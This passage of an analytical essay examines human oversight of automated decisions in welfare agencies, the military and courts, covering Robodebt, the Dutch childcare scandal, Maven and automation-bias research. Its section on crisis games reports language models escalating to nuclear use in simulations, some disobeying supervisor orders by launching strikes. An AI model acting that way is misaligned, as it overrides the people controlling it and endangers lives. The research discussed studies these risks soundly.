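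Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees, and the Constitutional Court dismissed their case in October 2026. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality. It said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official who legally holds that power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the judges decided they lacked jurisdiction, so they did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two of them dissented and would have struck the provisions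 down.

It is also unclear what Diella does. About a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told reporters that the project was still in development and that its team had only just finished the technical specifications. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* also reports that prosecutors suspect managers at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, though there is no sign that anybody used Diella to do it. In November 2026 Diella presented a new purchasing model in a video message, which is public relations work.

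US government agencies have been adopting AI while losing staff. Sanders and Schneier note that about 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits. They argue that software could have sped up the first review of documents, but that staff cuts may instead double the number of deaths. The administration also fired immigration judges despite a backlog of millions of cases. Cuts like these make automation more attractive and leave fewer people to check it.

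Roberts, Coleman and Umansky of the news organisation ProPublica reported in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) that a DOGE engineer used a language model to find contracts the veterans' department could cancel. The model was given only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It listed roughly 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. The engineer said nobody should simply do what his code recommended. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any, but they had to start from a list full of mistakes.

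An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, required agencies to introduce human oversight and a route of appeal for "high-impact" AI within a year, though officials can waive these requirements. The Medicare programme that pays vendors a share of the savings from rejecting wasteful treatment began in six states in January 2026. The agency in charge promises that licensed clinicians, not machines, will make the final decision to refuse treatment. But those clinicians work with the vendors, so the promise depends on how freely they can approve a treatment that the software has marked as wasteful.

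### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no calculation more advanced than division. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry that could compel witnesses, reconstructed the scheme in detail in its *Report*.

People on unemployment or student benefits in Australia had to report their income every fortnight, and the benefit for each fortnight depended on the income in it. The tax office often had only a total for the year. The scheme divided the total by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. If Y is the year's income, x(t) is what the person reported for fortnight t, and b(x) is the benefit due at income x, then the alleged debt D is a sum over the fortnights on benefit:

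D = Σ [b(x(t)) − b(Y/26)]

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The software averages her earnings over the whole year and assumes she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefit, so the department demands most of the benefit back. This method is reliable only for people with a steady income, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular incomes.

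When compliance officers found a mismatch, they used to ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department instead wrote to the recipient and asked her to explain the difference, sometimes for work she had done years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips, the system used the average. From 2016 most cases went through an online process with little or no involvement from an officer. By the end of that year the department was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as it had previously done in a year.

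When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

Several people inside the system saw the problem. In December 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that reached the cabinet left out their warning. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, sent detailed objections to the head of her department in 2017, but the averaging continued. Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings. An appeal could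 have produced a published decision for other recipients to use. The department kept sending the same demands to everyone else.

Legal aid lawyers finally went to the Federal Court on behalf of Deanna Amato, a recipient whose debt had been calculated by averaging. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that her debt was unlawful.

Ministers and senior officials controlled the scheme throughout, so Robodebt is not a case of machines taking over. Staff had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015. The software let the department do this to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the officer who might have phoned an employer. This supports Sanders and Schneier's view that the aims of the people in charge matter most. But it also shows that a decision can be very hard to change even when the rule is simple enough to explain in a sentence and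 a tribunal has already rejected it. The courts did stop the scheme, but only after four years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair involved more people and a more complicated model. Parents in the Netherlands receive an advance towards childcare costs and pay a share themselves. From the mid-2000s, the tax authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share. A mother who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her share could owe the full €10,000. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also denied her a normal repayment plan.

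The official inquiries don't support Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's claim that a self-learning system wrongly accused all of the roughly 35,000 families they count. The Dutch tax authority did use a model that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk, but the model selected applications for an official to examine. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input was discriminatory. Many other families came under suspicion because a special team was investigating their childminding agency, and officials then stopped payments to whole groups of parents. The compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

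So people took part at nearly every stage. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the official who reviewed an application that the system had scored as high-risk received no information about the reasons for the score. She could easily have taken a missing signature as confirmation of the risk. The rule, as the authority interpreted it, also left her little room for leniency.

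In its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. For years, judges had agreed that the law required full repayment. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in 2017 that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and her memo became public only in 2020.

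It took outsiders to stop it. The parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament kept raising the matter. In October 2019 the highest administrative court changed its interpretation of the law and allowed partial repayment. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

Humans already decided these parents' cases, so requiring a human decision would not have protected them. The parents needed an official who could see why the model had picked them and who could reclaim €200 instead of €10,000.

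### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some protect an official's discretion, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Worse, he says, the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing them. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Elected representatives or the public would then review the proposal.

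Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, but it does not affect everyone in the same way. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants used a prediction to decide about teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from software or an expert.

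This selective use of advice did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which was then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but if so, the result might not last. Selective use is a worse problem than simple deference, because an official who overrules the software only for people she sympathises with may look like a careful reviewer.

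Officials can catch a machine's mistakes when they have other information to check its output against. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answer child-abuse calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff saw a risk score for each family, but a technical fault had made some scores wrong. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the call and could look up the family's records.

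A language model's advice may be harder to check than a score, because the model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose. One group received sound advice from a language model, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice.

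In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles. Participants could consult a chatbot that the experimenters had secretly set to be right or wrong. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance but did not remove the effect.

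Even a little extra work can discourage people from disagreeing with an AI system. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 participants to check its suggestions. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they accepted more wrong suggestions as a result. Many offices work like this, requiring a written explanation to refuse a suggestion but only one click to approve it.

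None of these more recent experiments tested benefits assessors on real claims. Assessors have more experience than volunteers solving a puzzle, but they also have a queue of cases and a manager who tracks how many they finish. The results are good evidence that adding a person doesn't reliably remove a machine's errors, but not that human review is useless, since the staff in Pennsylvania did catch some errors.

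### What European law requires

The European right that Huq questions comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article covers significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", but makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Tax and benefits offices can often use this last exception.

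Because of the word "solely", an agency could try to avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token review isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score could be making automated decisions, even if every letter carries an official's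 name.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use to grant or reclaim benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

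These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes benefits systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 has no such limit, since it applies to any automated processing of personal data. A claimant wrongly told to repay A$10,000 has the same problem whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced the figure, which is a good reason to attach the main protections to the decision and its effects instead of to the technology.

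### What makes a final say real

Careful review takes a lot of paid staff time. If an officer had spent half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly reviews, the work would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 people working 37 hours each. Much of the saving from automation comes from not employing those people. An agency that promises both large savings and careful review of every case will therefore probably break one of those promises. Officers who review military targets can have far less than half an hour for each one.

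Reviewing a sample would cost less and could be more thorough, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But a sample protects the people outside it only if the agency corrects the rule when it finds a mistake. Robodebt's tribunal cases were a sort of sample, and the department corrected them one at a time instead of correcting the rule.

She also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. For the man with the damaged spine, this means his doctor's letter and perhaps a phone call to him. A summary by the software that recommended refusal isn't enough, because it may leave out the same facts that the recommendation missed. An office could ask her to form a provisional view before she sees the recommendation, at least in difficult cases. This would take longer, but she could then compare her own view with the machine's answer.

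An official can remain part of a process after losing the power to decide its outcome. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), by the journalist Colin Lecher, describes how this happened in Arkansas, where nurses had used their own judgment to set disabled people's hours of home care. Under a new system, a nurse still visited and asked the questions, but an algorithm set the hours. It cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, and the assessor could not change the result. Legal aid lawyers later persuaded a court to stop the state from using the system.

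A reviewer can be penalized informally for disagreeing with the software. A target for closed cases penalizes her if agreeing takes two minutes and overruling takes an hour. So does a rule that she must explain every disagreement to a supervisor but never has to explain an approval. Taylor and Palmen knew enough to object and did, but neither could make her superiors act. An office therefore has to protect the reviewer and also require somebody senior to answer her objection, preferably in a record that an auditor or court can read.

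An agency can test whether its reviewers have a real say by slipping files with known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch. How often reviewers overrule the system is less informative, since a low rate might mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. Publishing the test results would give voters and courts better evidence than an assurance that a human makes every final decision.

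Reviewers may also get worse at the job over time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can turn cancerous in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the fall. If assessors lose skill in the same way, they could miss more and more errors even with enough time and full authority. Having them decide some claims without the software every week would be a fairly easy precaution, and it would keep people in the office who could take the work back.

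## Armed forces: does competition push people out of command?

Trammell's claim that AI-run governments will out-compete the rest is easier to believe about armies than about courts, because an enemy can attack while an army is still deciding. An army can lose a battle in half an hour, whereas a benefits office that spends half an hour on each claim just needs more staff.

### The argument from speed

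The military version of the argument goes like this:

1. In combat, the side that finds its enemy, decides and fires first usually has an advantage.
2. As software speeds up the finding and the firing, the human decision becomes the slowest part.
3. A side that removes the human decision will therefore beat a side that keeps it.
4. Each side expects the other to remove it, so both do, even if both would rather not.

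Suppose a strike takes five hours from the first sighting of the target to the launch, and an officer spends ten minutes of that checking the target. Skipping her check would save about 3% of the time. If software cuts everything else to one minute, skipping the same ten-minute check would save more than 90%.

Some senior people in the American military accept this argument. General Chris Donahue told the journalist Katrina Manson that adversaries would make the choice for the United States, according to a review of her book (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Pentagon officials expect a war fought faster than humans can think.

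The third step is the weakest, because ten minutes matter only if something important changes in that time. A missile launcher on a lorry may drive away, but a bridge will stay where it is.

### Where seconds count

Missile defence is the best case for the argument. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and since the 1980s navies have used guns that can fire without human approval. People still decide when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may shoot at, so this is ordinary delegation.

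During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile. The Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire, but they had only about a minute, which gave them little chance to do more than trust the system.

Ukraine has a different reason to automate. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone's own software steers it for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army short of drones would have a strong reason to adopt it.

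But a person still chose the target. Both sides have also flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and keeps the pilot in control until impact. Competition favoured drones that could get through jamming, and full autonomy was only one way to build them. According to activists in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, armies have used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few places.

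The argument is much weaker for the decision to start a war. A faster system would have been worse in two Cold War crises. In October 1962, President Kennedy at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he had six days to think before he announced a blockade instead. In 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

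A country under nuclear attack may have only minutes before it loses the ability to respond. Nuclear powers have dealt with this partly by hiding missiles in submarines, so that a leader can wait and still retaliate. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, meant to order retaliation if the leadership was dead, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

Speed also helps little in ending a war, because the two sides have to believe each other. A government that couldn't stop its own machines couldn't credibly offer a ceasefire, so even a ruthless government has a reason to keep control of them.

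### Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza shows that an army can cut human review to almost nothing even when no faster enemy is forcing it to. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants. Six intelligence officers told him it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

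If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking 37,000 names would take roughly 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence. The account relies on anonymous officers, though several described the same practice.

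Hamas had no comparable system that the Israelis needed to outpace. Abraham's sources said that the pressure came from commanders who kept demanding more targets. The argument from speed doesn't explain this very well. A simpler explanation is that the software could produce a long list of targets with little human work, and careful checking would have added that work back.

### Maven and the war in Iran

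The United States has gone furthest in using AI for routine target selection. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes software that combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources on one map. Computer vision puts yellow boxes around possible targets. An officer can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program. This used to take eight or nine separate systems. Language models let staff ask about the data in plain English and can suggest what to do next.

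Special forces in Somalia found early versions of the software useless and disconnected them. Even later, Kraus writes, more than half of the detections there were wrong. The software improved, and by 2022 an American corps was using it to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in one day. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

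On 28 February 2026 the United States began bombing Iran and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but Manson told Hendrix that the number need not be due to AI. Staff can also prepare the target list for a planned campaign's opening strikes long in advance. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

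People have also quoted a much higher figure of over 5,000 targets a day, attributing it to an official via the magazine *Wired*. This seems to describe what the system could do, and the published figures from Iran are far lower. In Manson's book, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the old limit was about 100 targets a day, as CSIS's comparison implies, those two gains would raise it to 5,000.

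The difference affects whether people could have checked the targets. The table uses an assumed review time of ten minutes per target. Its last column shows how much time each target would get if 20 people each spent eight hours only on review.

| Targets a day | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts | Minutes per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average in Iran) | 57 | 7 | 28 |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 167 | 21 | 10 |
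| 5,000 (claimed capacity) | 833 | 104 | 2 |

A command fighting a large war can find seven people to check targets, and could find 104, though it might not want to. The figure of 20 reviewers comes from American exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An army that uses automation to cut staff gives up much of the time for review, as does a benefits office that does the same.

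An armed force could use some of the time that software saves to give officers longer to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, an analyst who spent 100 minutes on a target had three minutes to think about it. If software cut the collecting to one minute, an officer could think for ten minutes and still finish about nine times faster.

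Little public evidence shows which of these happened in Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that built Maven's software, declined to tell Al-Monitor how it had performed. Experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* say that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that routine use risks sacrificing human consideration for speed. Automation bias makes both worries plausible, but they are not measurements.

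On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, mostly students. American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to media reports, the building had once been part of a military complex. An out-of-date record could cause such a mistake with or without AI. A reviewer with ten minutes would catch it only by checking something newer, such as a recent photograph of the playground.

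Defenders of Maven reply that better information saves civilians. They point to a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul, made without Maven, that killed ten civilians. As with Arkin's robot soldiers, the technology might make each strike safer for civilians without reducing the total number killed. An army that makes 100 strikes and gets 10% wrong makes ten mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but the army makes 1,000 strikes, it makes 50 mistakes.

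### Language models in crisis games

Choosing targets is a much smaller decision than whether to fight at all. Researchers have studied how language models decide whether to fight by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries and ran each starting situation ten times per model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

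In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

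All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that was so close to the maximum that a rule simulating accidents pushed it to all-out war.

The result most relevant to the argument from speed is that GPT-5.2 escalated more when it faced a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, an army that adopted AI to keep up with a fast war would be using it under the kind of time pressure in which GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons most often.

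The game's design probably encouraged aggression. It had winners and losers, and the instructions gave the leaders personalities, including an unpredictable one. Some scenarios described a player's opportunity as one that might not come again. Payne included no human players, so the results don't show that people would have been more restrained.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much calmer answers with a different method. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, threatening or using nuclear weapons made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use made up less than 2%.

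The two results differ partly because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice had a separate 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would contain one. That is still far below 95%, so the competition and pressure in Payne's games probably mattered too.

The models were inconsistent even in the calmer study. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite recommendation. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. They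 had no expert answers for comparison, and a multiple-choice question leaves out most of what diplomats do.

People escalate as well, though the evidence here comes from students rather than generals. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same four crisis exercises that American university students had played. In the exercises with a second round, both the students and the models chose more severe actions in that round. The models' explanations were mostly about cooperation and stability. The models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second.

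Models released since these experiments may behave differently. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more immediate danger is that a tired leader picks from a list of options that a model drafted.

### What governments have agreed

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. Senior officials must review many such weapons before the armed forces develop or use them, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an emergency. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval.

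Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea. This fits the view that competition is less likely to push people out of command where leaders gain little from speed and could lose everything through a mistake.

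But nobody can easily check these promises. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones that looked identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no equivalent test. An inspector could watch a system wait for an officer to turn a key and still not know whether it would wait after a software update.

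Talks on other autonomous weapons have moved slowly. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva, where seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report that around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

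The conference instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a significant achievement and says a binding agreement is still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. A month earlier, 163 states had supported such a mandate in a UN committee.

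The majority could write a treaty without the countries that object, as governments did with landmines in 1997. But competition can undo such a treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and they would probably reject a ban on autonomous drones for the same reason.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, one of the firmest limits on American military AI was a clause in a supplier's contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude, the language model inside Maven, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered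 federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by the middle of the year.

The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a software company's directors, and an army can't easily plan a war around a supplier's moral objections. But "any lawful use" rules out only what the law prohibits, and Directive 3000.09 permits the weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

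The dispute also suggests that one company's refusal can delay the removal of people from a decision but can't prevent it if competitors are willing to help. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI company and couldn't quickly replace it on secret networks, so Anthropic had some leverage for a while. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply those networks, and Michael says the Pentagon will never again rely on one model.

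### What commanders want

Commanders have strong practical reasons to keep control. A weapon that picks the wrong target may kill their own soldiers, as the Patriot did, or start a fight they were trying to avoid. They also answer for what their forces do, sometimes before a court, and few people want to be responsible for something they couldn't have stopped. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, told the Senate that he didn't think robots should decide whether to take a human life.

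Donahue, who used Maven to help Ukraine, expects everything of this kind to be automated eventually. Two generals can't represent all officers, but their views are easier to reconcile than they seem. Generals have never approved every shot. They tell thousands of people what to achieve and accept that those people will make many decisions themselves, including some the generals wouldn't like. Machines that followed their orders exactly would give generals more control than they have now.

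The officers who lose control would mostly be the commander's subordinates, such as the analyst who has two minutes for each target or the captain who might have asked why a school was on the list. Their objections slow an army down, but they have also helped restrain rulers who wanted to misuse it. A commander who wants to keep his own control therefore has no particular reason to protect his subordinates' control.

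## Courts: can a machine judge, and would people accept its rulings?

Governments have reason to want machine judges even though courts, unlike armies, aren't under pressure to decide within seconds. Courts have backlogs, and a case that takes three years and costs more than the sum in dispute serves the parties poorly. Whether machines can do a judge's job depends on the part of the job.

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because of marks on the floor, and the law lets him charge for anything beyond "fair wear and tear". A program might predict that the tenant will win because 80% of tenants in similar cases do. Applying settled law requires working out what caused the marks and whether courts have counted such marks as wear in earlier cases. But if a wheelchair made the marks and no court has ever ruled on wheelchairs, the judge has to decide what the law should mean, and her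 ruling may bind other landlords and tenants.

A machine that predicts case outcomes well may still apply the law badly. A program that always answered "tenant" would be right in 80% of these cases without reading any of them, but it would be wrong about every landlord with a good claim. Skill at applying settled law also doesn't show that a machine would make good new law in a case like the wheelchair case, which has no settled answer.

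### Predicting what will happen

Computers have been fairly good at legal prediction for years. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017) describes a program that correctly predicted about 70% of the court's decisions over two centuries, using facts such as which lower court had heard the case. *The Judge Variable* (2025) compares models trained on individual judges' past rulings with a general model. If knowing the judge improves the prediction, similar cases are probably getting different results from different judges. Such inconsistency is a fair criticism of human courts, but a model trained on one judge's rulings would copy her bad habits too.

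The best-known study of prediction in courts, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), used records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. At bail hearings, judges had to decide whether each defendant should wait for trial in jail, and state law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't come back to court. They released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. They also released nearly half of the 1% whom the study's program ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released from this group failed to appear.

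Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so when the program would release a man whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check. The judge may also have had a good reason that isn't in the file, such as the man telling her he was leaving for Mexico.

Kleinberg and his co-authors partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Say a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 out of 100 similar ones. The program looks only at the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and picks the ten it would have jailed. That leaves 80 people, as many as the strict judge released, so researchers can compare how many in each group missed court. The program did considerably better than the strict judges.

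This comparison works only where the program would jail more people than a lenient judge did. To estimate the effect of letting the program make every decision, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records, though they tested how much the results depended on this assumption. They estimated that the program could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

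These are impressive results for an old statistical method. But bail is unusual because a court finds out within months whether a released defendant came back. No later event shows whether a contract was unfair or a custody decision was right.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered how far a judge may rely on a prediction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the trial judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company kept its formula secret, so Loomis couldn't challenge how it weighed his information. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. But it ruled that a score can't determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing scores must include warnings about the tool's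 limits. One warning is that the score describes groups of similar offenders, not the individual defendant. These limits are sensible, but even a judge who has read the warnings may not know how much the score influenced her.

### Applying settled law

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or went against it. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges much more than precedent did. Precedent influenced GPT-4o more than sympathy did, and the same was true of law students in the earlier research.

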